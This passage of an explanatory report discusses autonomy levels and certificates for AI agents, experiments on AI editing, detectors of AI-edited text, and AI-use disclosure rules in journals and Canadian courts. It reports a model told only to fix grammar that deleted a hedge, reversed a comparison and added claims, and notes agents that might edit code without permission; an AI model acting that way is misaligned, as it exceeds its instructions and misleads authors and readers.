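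### Why autonomy is not the same as risk

An agent can work without supervision and still be unable to do much damage. Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day. An agent that has many tools but regularly asks for its user's opinion has more agency and less autonomy.

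A rule based only on autonomy levels would be stricter about the agent when it fixes a copy of the online shop's code on an isolated computer at level 5 than when it edits the live checkout page at level 4. Yet if the agent fails on the isolated computer, the programmer loses little more than time, while one careless approval of a change to the live page could overcharge thousands of customers.

Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an AI's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue, as a risk threshold. A company might therefore consider a level 5 agent that earns money unaided more dangerous than a level 4 agent that can't. Feng and colleagues point out that the risks are similar if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from its user to succeed.

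Defenders of levels can reply that nobody has to use them alone. If the tools and the task stay the same, moving from level 4 to level 5 removes a chance for someone to notice a mistake. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it assumes the person would have noticed. If the user can't follow the work, an approval step may add delay and very little safety. Levels are therefore more useful alongside a description of what the agent can change and whether anyone can reverse it.

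### Certifying a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose one way to combine the two, an *autonomy certificate* that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model and set of tools in a given environment. The certificate would come from an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR or a company.

The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifying body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool for editing databases, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change could go through a faster review.

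With certificates, evaluators could concentrate on long-term planning in level 4 and 5 agents, and on when and how level 2 and 3 agents ask for feedback. Developers could use certificates to choose agents that work well together. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit them easily.

The certificate would appeal to a rule-maker mainly because the developer would no longer make the final decision on its own classification, as an employer in New York effectively does. Certifying a maximum level also partly solves the problem of changing levels, because the certificate covers the whole session, but it ignores the lower levels. If the shop's coding agent has a setting that lets it work unsupervised, its certificate must cover that setting, even for a team that always approves each edit. The developer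 could offer a version without the setting and certify it separately, which would be useful to cautious employers.

The proposed method for measuring autonomy has a more serious problem. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, either a person or another AI, stands by. The evaluator first chooses a success threshold, *T*. If the agent reaches *T* with no help, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the user starts approving and rejecting its actions, as at level 4, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches *T*. To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect and move up or down.

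Suppose *T* is 90% and the coding agent fixes 60% of bugs alone, 80% when a user approves its steps and 93% when the user also gives advice. The evaluation would place it at level 3. But in ordinary use the agent might never ask for advice, and might change the code without permission even when its fix is wrong. Autonomy is defined by how much user involvement the agent's design requires, but the evaluation measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. An unreliable agent could therefore receive a reassuringly low autonomy level even if nobody supervises it.

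The certifying body could prevent this by checking whether the agent stops and waits at the points described in the autonomy case. That check would be simpler than the assisted evaluation and more useful to anyone relying on the certificate.

### How agent surveys and governments use levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to real products. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least level 2 and meet other requirements, such as being able to make three tool calls in a row without help.

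Many products were assigned a range of levels. Chat assistants generally operate at levels 1 to 3, but one product can include ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" function at levels 3 to 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent covers levels 2 to 4. Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, are at levels 4 and 5. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while an employee sets up an agent, and at level 5 once an event such as a database change triggers that agent.

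These ranges are useful descriptions. Staufer and colleagues warn, for example, that people using ChatGPT Agent may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences, because the same interface answers questions and acts on the web. But a range of 3 to 5 is too wide to base a rule's requirements on, since it includes both agents that regularly ask for advice and agents that accept none.

The AI Agent Index uses autonomy levels to choose and compare agents, but doesn't attach any requirements to the levels. The levels also help show where information is missing. According to the index's website, 13 of the agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

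Governments have mostly used autonomy levels as guidance too. *Autonomy*, from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, adapts SAE's six driving levels to technology in general. At the lowest level, a person runs a script whose outcome they fully know and control. At the highest, a machine does the task alone. The laboratory wants the levels to help people understand how much human oversight a technology requires.

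Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, treats autonomy as one of several factors that affect risk. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. This approach addresses the objections to autonomy levels better than a single ranking would, because an organisation has to consider separately what an agent may do and when it needs approval.

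Binding rules for cars depend on autonomy levels. California's regulations on testing self-driving vehicles cover SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5, so a manufacturer needs a permit to test a Level 3 car on public roads but not to test a Level 2 car. The boundary is workable because driving is a fairly well-defined task and the main question is whether a person must watch the road throughout. But the permit requirement gives manufacturers a reason to describe a borderline feature as Level 2.

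No binding rule for AI agents appears to depend on a numbered level. The EU's AI Act comes close, because it will require human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". But the Act has no scale for measuring autonomy, and it lists risk and context as separate factors.

### What definitions can settle and what needs data

Careful definitions can settle some disputes without any experiment. The bug fix alone shows that the 1978 scale and the user-role scale measure different things, so no study could determine which one gives the "true" level of the second phase. Definitions can also expose gaps in a rule. If the online shop required "human approval above level 3", its programmers wouldn't know which actions needed approval or whether a reviewing AI could give it.

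The shop could instead write, "The agent may not change the live checkout code until the person who requested the work has approved that change." This rule specifies the action, when approval is needed and who must give it, without using an autonomy level. Levels are still a convenient shorthand for comparing products, but they add less to a rule as it becomes more precise.

The agent index can't show whether different people would classify the same session alike. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields. But those fields include simple facts such as prices and release dates, and one of the scale's inventors worked on the index. A better test would have programmers and auditors who know the scale only from its definitions classify recordings of the same coding sessions.

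Only data can show how people behave at each level of autonomy. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with the researcher Kaber that existing models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that there is a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations. They want research to move from artificial situations towards real workplace problems. A laboratory finding that people stay alert at one level and lose focus at the next might therefore not apply to a programmer with a deadline.

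A software company could test whether having programmers approve each of an AI's edits keeps out more faulty changes than having them only watch. It could randomly assign its programmers to one role or the other, give both groups the same bugs and tools, and count how many faulty changes reached the finished code. If the counts were similar, requiring approval for every edit would be hard to justify, even if an autonomy scale placed the two levels far apart.

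## What experiments show about AI editing and meaning

Rules that exempt editing are based on the assumption that help with language does not change the substance. If so, readers lose little from an exemption for copy editing, such as the one Springer Nature used to have. Researchers have tested this assumption by having AI help with essays and comparing the results with what people write alone. Others have studied whether anyone can tell that AI edited a text, which matters to a journal editor or a judge who sees only the final version.

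### Writing an essay with a chatbot at hand

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, paid 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate their essay at all. In total, 28 used it lightly, meaning it wrote less than 40% of their text, and 27 relied on it heavily.

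The heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without AI to write an essay that took no side. This is a relative increase, so if 35% of unaided essays had been neutral, about 59% of heavily assisted ones would have been. The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs. The light users' essays and ratings resembled those of people without AI.

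The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's opinion. Participants were randomly given access to it but chose how much to use it, and people with no firm view about money may be more willing to let it write the essay. The questionnaire beforehand included questions about AI and writing habits but not about money, so there is no record of each participant's initial views on the topic. The result for light users is mildly reassuring, but many of them only looked up information or asked for advice, which isn't editing.

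Abdulhai and colleagues also studied higher-stakes writing, the peer reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and another that a detector classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. That difference is 0.3 points, not the full point reported in the paper's abstract. The AI reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on whether other researchers could reproduce the work, and less likely to comment on clarity. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be less careful to begin with, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

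*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises an experiment by Baumler and colleagues in which 81 participants edited drafts written by a model. Their edits moved the text towards their own style, but it stayed closer to the model's style than to what they wrote unaided. This gives some support to SAGE's rule that a passage created mainly by AI still counts as AI-generated after heavy revision, although the experiment measured style and SAGE is concerned with content.

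### Eighty-six essays revised by students and by machines

Abdulhai and colleagues' other experiment is closer to what publishers mean by editing. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote short opinion pieces about self-driving cars, and each revised their draft after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each student's revision with several machine revisions of the same text.

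The researchers gave the models five different instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph alone, or expand on its ideas. They tested each instruction with and without the expert's feedback.

To measure changes in meaning, they used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted each essay as a point on a chart, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. When models revised under the general instruction, the arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a part of the chart that contained no student's essay.

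A long arrow shows that a text changed, but not how. Embeddings respond to claims, but also to vocabulary and tone, both of which the models changed. Their general revisions, for instance, cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, replacing phrases like "I think" with more formal wording. An essay could therefore move a long way on the chart with its argument intact. Adding a single "not" could reverse a claim, yet the essay might hardly move. The researchers got similar results with a second kind of embedding, so the findings are less likely to be a quirk of one program, but that check doesn't separate meaning from style.

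The wording of the instructions matters too. The prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so it isn't surprising that the essays changed a lot. The grammar prompt had much smaller effects. Without the expert's feedback, GPT-5 mini's grammar revisions moved the essays by 0.051 on the chart's scale, compared with 0.240 for its "minimal" ones. For Gemini, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347.

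According to the paper's abstract, even grammar edits significantly altered meaning, but this refers to models that had also received the expert's feedback. That feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so models asked to fix grammar also had advice on improving the argument, which someone who clicks "fix grammar" in a word processor doesn't supply. On the second kind of embedding, adding the feedback roughly tripled the shift in meaning from GPT-5 mini's grammar edits, from 0.013 to 0.042.

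The experiment's average results support a distinction between correcting and rewriting, like Elsevier's distinction between basic checks and substantive changes to sentences. They are much better evidence against exempting "polishing" or "rephrasing" than against exempting grammar correction. But individual corrections may still do serious damage that doesn't show up in an average.

### A grammar correction that changed the conclusion

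One student ended by arguing that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Given the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku made three kinds of changes to this passage.

The AI deleted "perhaps", which turned a tentative conclusion into a firm one. It also reversed the comparison in the student's reason, which became "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". That is a reason to think America *is* ready, so it contradicts the sentence's conclusion. The AI also added claims the student hadn't made, including that the difficult transition would last until production costs came down. The student's sentences contained no grammatical errors for these changes to correct.

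The loss of "perhaps" is the easiest of these changes to miss, because the new sentence reads well and still seems to match the student's view. In a medical paper, a similar edit could turn "the drug may reduce pain" into "the drug reduces pain". The Civil Justice Council's proposed ban on rephrasing witnesses' evidence would have covered such a change, since it named "strengthening".

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed writers' conclusions. The passages they selected show that this can happen, but a rule-maker also needs to know how often. Readers could measure this by listing the claims in each original and corrected essay, without knowing which was which, and then counting the claims that were added, removed, or made stronger or weaker. Exempting grammar corrections from oversight would be hard to defend if one in 20 altered a claim, but easier if only one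 in 2,000 did, because human copy editors might well alter claims more often than that.

### Models that edit more lightly

The three models in the essay experiment were small and cheap, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The newer models probably follow more closely an instruction to correct only grammar. Running them on the same 86 essays would be a good way to check, because the students' own revisions are available for comparison.

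Developers can also train a model to make small edits. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for arguments in online discussions that were abusive, overemotional or unclear. They had noticed that models tend to scatter many changes across a text, some of which make sense only together, so a writer can't accept one and refuse another.

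The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by rewarding it for edits that passed three automatic checks. The edited sentence had to stay similar to the original, be fluent, and have a pattern of added and deleted words that resembled human editing. For the last check, they used about 173,000 edits that people had made to Wikipedia, news and research articles. The model earned a further reward if the whole argument became more appropriate. In automatic and human evaluations, it outperformed earlier systems at human-like editing. After several rounds of edits, the arguments were almost as appropriate as ones that another system had rewritten completely.

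However, the similarity check relies on embeddings, and its threshold is low enough that almost all the human edits would pass. Deleting "perhaps" would very likely pass too. Presenting each edit as a separate suggestion is more useful, but only for writers who read the suggestions. The student would have seen a proposal to delete one word and could have rejected it, whereas Claude Haiku's version came as a finished paragraph.

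### Telling edited text from generated text

If a rule exempts editing but not drafting, an editor who doubts a declaration will want to know whether the AI edited the text or drafted it. Ordinary AI detectors are poor at telling the two apart. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash produce new versions. They used some prompts to have it refine the existing abstract and another to have it write a new one from the article. They then ran all the abstracts through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero.

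Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the versions that AI had refined from the abstract alone and 97% of those AI had written from scratch, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 84%. Both detectors are therefore good at not flagging text written without AI, but a flag could mean either kind of help. Karr and colleagues describe the refined abstracts as a stand-in for editing that complies with guidelines. This description is generous, because the prompt asked for better prose with at least some changes and wasn't limited to grammar.

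Newer detectors are designed for edited text. One approach looks for the boundary between human and machine passages, but in real collaborations the two often alternate too quickly for this to work. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study of 1,445 jointly written texts in which, for nearly half, the average unbroken stretch by either the person or the AI was three sentences or fewer. When AI paraphrases a whole paragraph, there is no boundary, because every sentence combines the person's idea with the machine's words.

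In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to estimate the amount of editing. Three of the four work at Pangram Labs, which sells the Pangram detector. They took human texts from before 2022, such as news articles and product reviews, and had three AI models edit them using prompts from a list of 303. They measured how far each edited version had moved from the original in two ways, by the distance between their embeddings and by the share of phrases in the edited version that had no close match in the original. Then they trained a model to predict this amount from the edited version alone, because an editor or teacher rarely has the original.

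EditLens can also sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated by applying two cut-offs to its score. It was right on 90% of the researchers' test texts, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram. It also ranked nine functions of the writing assistant Grammarly sensibly, with the lowest scores for "Fix any mistakes" and the highest for summarising and adding detail.

### What 273,420 edited texts showed

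EditLens places edited text on a scale between human and machine writing. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested whether edited text lies between the two. They had three open models edit about 1,000 human texts, ranging from encyclopedia articles to short stories, using 31 prompts. They then compared the resulting 273,420 edited texts with human and fully AI-generated ones on 14 features of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary.

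Generated text had a recognisable style, with a more varied vocabulary and more even word use than human writing. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the originals, and its word use was slightly less even. At least on these features, heavier editing doesn't simply make human prose more and more like generated prose.

A simple classifier using the 14 features correctly sorted 75% of texts into the three groups. It mistook 32% of AI-edited texts for human ones, but only about 6% for generated ones. It also labelled 19% of human texts as AI-edited, which would be a serious problem if a journal used it to check authors' declarations.

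Shan and colleagues also tested a version of EditLens. With both methods set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, EditLens detected 91% of the edited texts and the simple classifier detected 34%. The simple classifier was very good at separating edited from generated text, but EditLens was much worse. When EditLens sorted all 273,420 edited texts into three groups, it classified 68% as edited, 27% as generated and 5% as human. An author who honestly declared AI editing could therefore appear to have understated their use of AI.

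The same request could also lead to different verdicts depending on which AI carried it out. EditLens classed 40% of Llama's edits as fully generated but only 12% of GPT-OSS's, although both models received the same prompts. One model may have rewritten more, but an author choosing a tool wouldn't know that.

EditLens classified as human 42% of the texts that AI had only been asked to correct for spelling, grammar and punctuation. Whether this is a mistake depends on the journal's disclosure rule. The label would suit Elsevier, which exempts such corrections, but at a journal that follows ICMJE it would miss AI use that should be disclosed.

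The study provides less evidence about light editing than its size suggests. The researchers asked the models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of each text, and in about half the results the measured change was between 60% and 80%. Only 2% of the texts had changed by a fifth or less, the range where most exempt editing would fall, and EditLens classified 58% of those as human. Shan and colleagues also chose EditLens's cut-offs using test texts from the same collection, which probably makes its results look better than they are.

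### Finding the edited words

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, moved from whole texts to individual words. For each word, their detector estimates whether AI changed it and, if so, by how much. The average of the first estimate gives the scope of the editing, *Q*, and the average size of the changes among affected words gives its intensity, *M*. Multiplying them gives the overall amount:

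*S* = *Q* × *M*

If AI lightly alters 40 words in a 100-word paragraph, with an average intensity of 0.2, *S* is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. If it drastically changes only 10 words, with an intensity of 0.8, *S* is again 0.08. A single score would not distinguish the two paragraphs, but MixDetect shows that AI smoothed the first throughout and rewrote one part of the second.

MixDetect ranks a random edited word above a random unedited one about 88% of the time. Bao and colleagues also tried it on the 86 essays about self-driving cars. The students' first drafts and their own revisions both had an average score of 0.0109. The AI-edited versions averaged 0.594, and each scored higher than both drafts by the same student. The detector was evidently responding to AI editing and not to revision in general.

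Detectors often do worse on material unlike their training data, so both teams tested theirs on emails and on text from an AI model not used in training. The table uses macro-F1, which measures how well a detector finds the texts in each group without including texts from other groups. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector and test | Familiar texts | Emails | Unfamiliar AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens, tested by Thai and colleagues | 0.904 | 0.866 | 0.850 |
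| Smaller EditLens, tested by Bao and colleagues | 0.881 | 0.674 | 0.860 |
| MixDetect, tested by Bao and colleagues | 0.916 | 0.865 | 0.893 |

Most of the drops are modest. But the smaller version of EditLens dropped far more on emails than the version its developers tested, so a published error rate may not apply to the version a journal runs. Even 90% accuracy would mean about 100 wrong labels for every 1,000 submissions. Bao and colleagues themselves advise against relying on MixDetect alone to decide misconduct cases.

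### How much changed and what changed

EditLens and MixDetect estimate how much AI changed a text, but most rules depend on what kind of change it made. The example of the student's "perhaps" shows that the amount of change can be a poor guide to the kind.

MixDetect learns from labels on the words in the edited text, so deleted words get no label. If AI only deleted "perhaps", the training data would record no editing. One of EditLens's two measures also ignores deletions. For the other, EditLens sets a minimum distance below which a text still counts as human, to avoid labeling someone's work AI-edited over a comma or a typo. That is reasonable for commas, but it could also exempt the deletion of "perhaps".

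An added word isn't much easier to catch. If AI inserts "not" into a 200-word abstract, that word gets MixDetect's maximum intensity label of 1, so the whole abstract scores 1/200, or 0.005. That is less than half the average score of the students' untouched drafts, even though the abstract may now report the opposite result. A text in which AI smoothed every sentence but left all the claims intact would get a high score.

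Commercial labels don't solve this. Pangram now separates light from moderate AI assistance, but The Decoder reports that the company calls the boundaries "more of an art than a science". The free version labels lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated. A journal can't assume that Pangram's threshold for "moderate" matches the journal's own threshold for "substantive".

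The detector that Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built in *Beyond the Final Actor* comes closer to the distinctions in the rules, because it tries to identify a text's creator and editor separately. It uses the structure of the argument as evidence of who created the text, and the style of its smaller units as evidence of who edited it. It did better than 12 other methods.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) that general-purpose AI models can now do something similar without special training. They gave each model a single document and asked who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94% accuracy for prose and 97% for ideas. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, it attributed the ideas correctly 99% of the time and the prose 81% of the time.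 The best models also very rarely mistook human prose for AI prose. Gemini 4 Carbon did so for just one in 9,687 human documents.

This is an advance for rules that exempt help with wording but not with ideas. An editor could use it to question an author who had declared only "language polishing" for a paper whose ideas also seemed to come from AI. The evidence is weaker for people who put an AI's ideas into their own words, because those examples were all stories, and a plot may be easier to recognise than a hypothesis. The definition of AI-written prose is also a problem. The test data counted prose as AI-written after any AI edit, and in one collection the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram Labs, didn't score Pangram on those texts because its threshold for calling prose AI-written is higher.

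Knowing exactly who had the ideas wouldn't reveal the altered conclusion. Desai and colleagues' method attributes a document's ideas to AI if AI supplied at least half of them. It would correctly count the student's essay as human, since nearly all of the argument was the student's, even though one sentence gets the comparison backwards.

A reader who compares the edited text with the original can see immediately, without a detector, that "perhaps" has gone and can judge whether it matters. Keeping tracked changes, as Elsevier advises, therefore protects meaning better than a detection score does. This advice is hardest to follow when software corrects sentences as the author types, because there may never be a separate original to keep.

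## What field data show about disclosure of AI use

AI detectors make too many mistakes to prove how someone used AI, so most journals and courts rely on people to declare it. Very few people do, but a missing declaration doesn't prove that someone broke a rule, just as a missing audit in New York doesn't. The person may have had nothing to declare, or may have told an editor privately.

### Seventy-six declarations in 75,000 papers

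He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 highly ranked journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy on AI writing, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

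To estimate how much AI text the papers contained, He and Bu relied on the fact that language models overuse certain words. Their main method counts the adjectives in a large group of abstracts and finds the mixture of human and AI writing that best fits the counts. For a single adjective, the idea is:

observed rate = (1 − *α*) × human rate + *α* × AI rate

Here *α* is the AI share. Suppose "intricate" appears once in every 1,000 abstracts that people write and 11 times in every 1,000 that AI writes. If it appears three times in every 1,000 abstracts this year, *α* is 0.2, or 20%. The real method fits all the adjectives together. It estimates *α* for the whole group and can't identify which papers used AI.

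Two other methods based on word counts had correlations above 0.9 with the main estimate. ZeroGPT, an online detector that works differently, had a correlation of only 0.66.

The estimated AI share rose sharply from 2023, and He and Bu found no significant difference in growth between journals with and without AI policies. Nearly all the policies allow AI if authors declare it, so an author who uses AI and says so adds to the growth while obeying the rule. Only the 27 bans aimed to prevent AI writing, and these were too few to analyse separately. The paper's title nevertheless presents the result as a failure to curb AI writing.

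The disclosure figures are more relevant to whether authors follow the rules. He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers. Of the 75,172 published since the start of 2023, only 76 disclosed AI writing help in their methods or acknowledgements, about one in 1,000. The rate rose from 0.01% at the beginning of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. For the first quarter of 2025, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

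That ratio isn't a count of violations. He and Bu acknowledge that they can't separate permitted polishing from undisclosed writing. SAGE, for example, lets a chemist have AI rephrase her whole abstract without declaring it, yet the adjectives the AI introduces would still raise the estimated AI share. He and Bu also don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some of the papers probably appeared before their journal had one.

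The count of disclosures may also be too low, because it covers only the methods and acknowledgements sections, and many journals, including Elsevier's, want the statement in a separate section before the references. The estimate of AI use is uncertain too, because it describes the group as a whole. The estimated share could be small even if every author used AI for a few sentences.

Even so, exemptions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If nine in ten of the apparent AI users had nothing to declare, the number of papers that needed a declaration would still be four times the number that carried one. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with AI policies, which is close to the share of journals that had one. This suggests that publishing a policy does little to make authors disclose, although the comparison is rough because some journals publish many more papers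 than others.

### What changes when a form asks

Most journals that require disclosure require it in the paper itself, and only a few ask for it in the submission system or cover letter. Suppose the epidemiologist in São Paulo tells her editor in a cover letter that a chatbot translated her discussion section, but doesn't mention it in the paper. A researcher who searches published papers would count her as not disclosing, while one with access to the journal's correspondence would count her as disclosing, so disclosure rates from the two sources aren't directly comparable.

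A form probably also changes what authors do. An author who has to volunteer a statement can forget it, or may never have read the policy. A compulsory question reaches everyone at submission, and an author who wants to hide AI use has to answer falsely rather than just omit a statement. If only the editor sees the answer, the author also has less reason to worry about what readers will think.

The wording of the question would also affect the disclosure rate. An author who used AI only to correct her grammar should answer yes to "Did you use any AI tool?" but might answer no to "Did AI generate any content?" Equally honest authors could therefore produce a high rate on the first question and a low rate on the second. A journal could measure how asking affects disclosure by including the question for a random half of its submissions.

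The Provincial Court of British Columbia requires lawyers and litigants to disclose the extent of their AI use when a judge asks (Mach, 2026, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*). This avoids thousands of routine declarations, but it works only if the judge has a reason to ask and the person can remember how they used AI.

### The Federal Court's co-author test

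Canada's Federal Court, which hears many challenges to immigration decisions, has required AI declarations since December 2023. The current notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires the first paragraph of a document to state that the document contains AI-generated content. The declaration may also identify the AI-generated paragraphs. Lawyers and people representing themselves must make the declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only offers suggestions or criticism and a person makes the changes manually.

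Justice Alan Diner explained the rule in a YouTube video in November 2024. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*, reports his advice: lawyers should ask whether AI is doing something they would have "previously given to an associate", a law student or someone else in the firm. The notice and the video together give these answers:

| What the AI does | Declaration? |
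|---|---|
| Checks grammar and spelling, or simplifies wording in a grammar checker | No |
| Criticises a draft, which the lawyer then revises by hand | No |
| Finds the leading cases, which the lawyer then verifies | Yes |
| Assesses the other side's argument, and the lawyer pastes in parts of the answer | Yes |
| Translates a passage | Yes |
| Touches up a translation the lawyer wrote | No |

The comparison with an associate is memorable but too broad, because associates also proofread and the court doesn't want lawyers to declare proofreading software. The condition that a person makes changes manually is also awkward. If AI suggests a better version of a clumsy sentence, a lawyer who types it in seems to be exempt. One who clicks "accept" has arguably filed text that came directly from AI, even though the judge receives the same sentence.

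Diner's exemption for simplifying is no easier to apply. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in October 2025 that using AI to cut a judge's own draft from 30 pages to 15 "starts morphing more into" the substance of the decision (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). A lawyer who simplifies a long argument with a grammar checker could be making just as large a change.

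### Five declarations and a $100 penalty

When Diner recorded his video, the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. Crampton later put the number at "three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings in 2024, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. The Canadian Bar Association meets regularly with the court's judges, and its *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) give the total in May 2025 as "only 4–5". In October 2025, Crampton said that very few lawyers had declared AI use.

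If AI had drafted part of only 1% of the 2024 filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations. Crampton suggested that people either weren't using AI to draft, didn't know about the rule or were deliberately ignoring it. The judges doubt the first explanation because more than half of the people at one immigration meeting said they used AI. But people who use AI only to answer email or check grammar would also have said yes, so their answers are weak evidence of how many declarations are missing.

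The court has caught some people who should have declared their use of AI. In *Hussein*, an immigration case, judges' staff couldn't find several decisions that the applicants' lawyer had cited. He admitted using Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, only after the court had issued four directions. He hadn't checked the tool's output, which included two made-up cases and a made-up legal test for admitting new evidence, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025).

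In June 2025 Associate Judge Catharine Moore ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally. In her order (Federal Court, 2025), she described the "real issue" as his failure to declare the AI use, not the use itself. She kept the amount low partly because he had apologised and hadn't charged his clients for the work. She also criticised the government's side for not responding to any of the four directions, and said it should have reported the invented cases if it noticed them.

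The other side's silence in *Hussein* shows a weakness in the rule. Diner had said the court hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking once a declaration alerted them. *Hussein* had no declaration, but the court's repeated requests for the missing cases should have been an even clearer warning.

Four days before the costs order, the court had added a warning to its general guidelines. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, people who don't declare AI use may have to pay costs or explain why they shouldn't be held in contempt.

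In July 2025 the Federal Court removed a self-represented man's documents from the file in an employment dispute because they cited an invented case, and ordered him to pay $500 (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*). According to the ruling, the man knew about the declaration rule from an earlier decision but still hadn't filed a declaration after admitting that he had used AI. By March 2026 the penalties had become heavier. Singh (2026), in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*, describes an order against an Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer, on a scale meant to cover much more of the other side's legal fees than usual.

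All three cases involved invented law. A lawyer who files accurate AI-drafted paragraphs without a declaration also breaks the rule, but the document is unlikely to reveal the violation. The penalties therefore give lawyers a much stronger reason to check their citations than to declare AI use.

As Moore noted in *Hussein*, Ontario's rule requires a lawyer to certify that every authority cited in a written argument is authentic. The lawyer in *Hussein* could not honestly have signed that certificate without looking up the cases he cited, whichever tool he used. According to Mach, the Court of King's Bench in Saskatchewan also makes the person filing a document responsible for its accuracy.

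Another Canadian body, the Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB), bases its rule on how much AI changed the text. Since September 2026, its practice notice has applied to content "created or materially changed by AI". The word "materially" may exclude small edits such as corrected commas, but people still have to judge whether a rephrased account of why they fled a country counts as materially changed.

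### Why people say nothing

Some people probably don't know what they are supposed to declare. In May 2025, 17 months after the Federal Court's first notice, a representative of intellectual property lawyers was still asking when the court required a declaration. According to the CBA minutes, changing uses of AI continue to "blur boundaries". Visto.ai, the tool in *Hussein*, could also have caused doubt. Diner had said that the rule doesn't cover legal research software but does cover asking generative AI for the leading cases, and Visto.ai fits both descriptions.

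Journal policies can be similarly unclear to authors. According to He and Bu, 96.8% of journals allow AI help with writing and editing, but only 62.9% allow help with language and grammar. Few editors would allow the first and forbid the second, so the lower figure more likely reflects policies that don't mention grammar. Authors must then guess whether such a small use is allowed, exempt or too minor to mention.

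Fear of how others will react may keep people from disclosing AI use even when the rule is clear. He and Bu suggest that authors worry about stricter scrutiny, biased reviews and damage to their reputations. They cite two experimental papers from 2025 that support this concern. Schilke and Reimann reported that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll found a "social evaluation penalty" for using AI.

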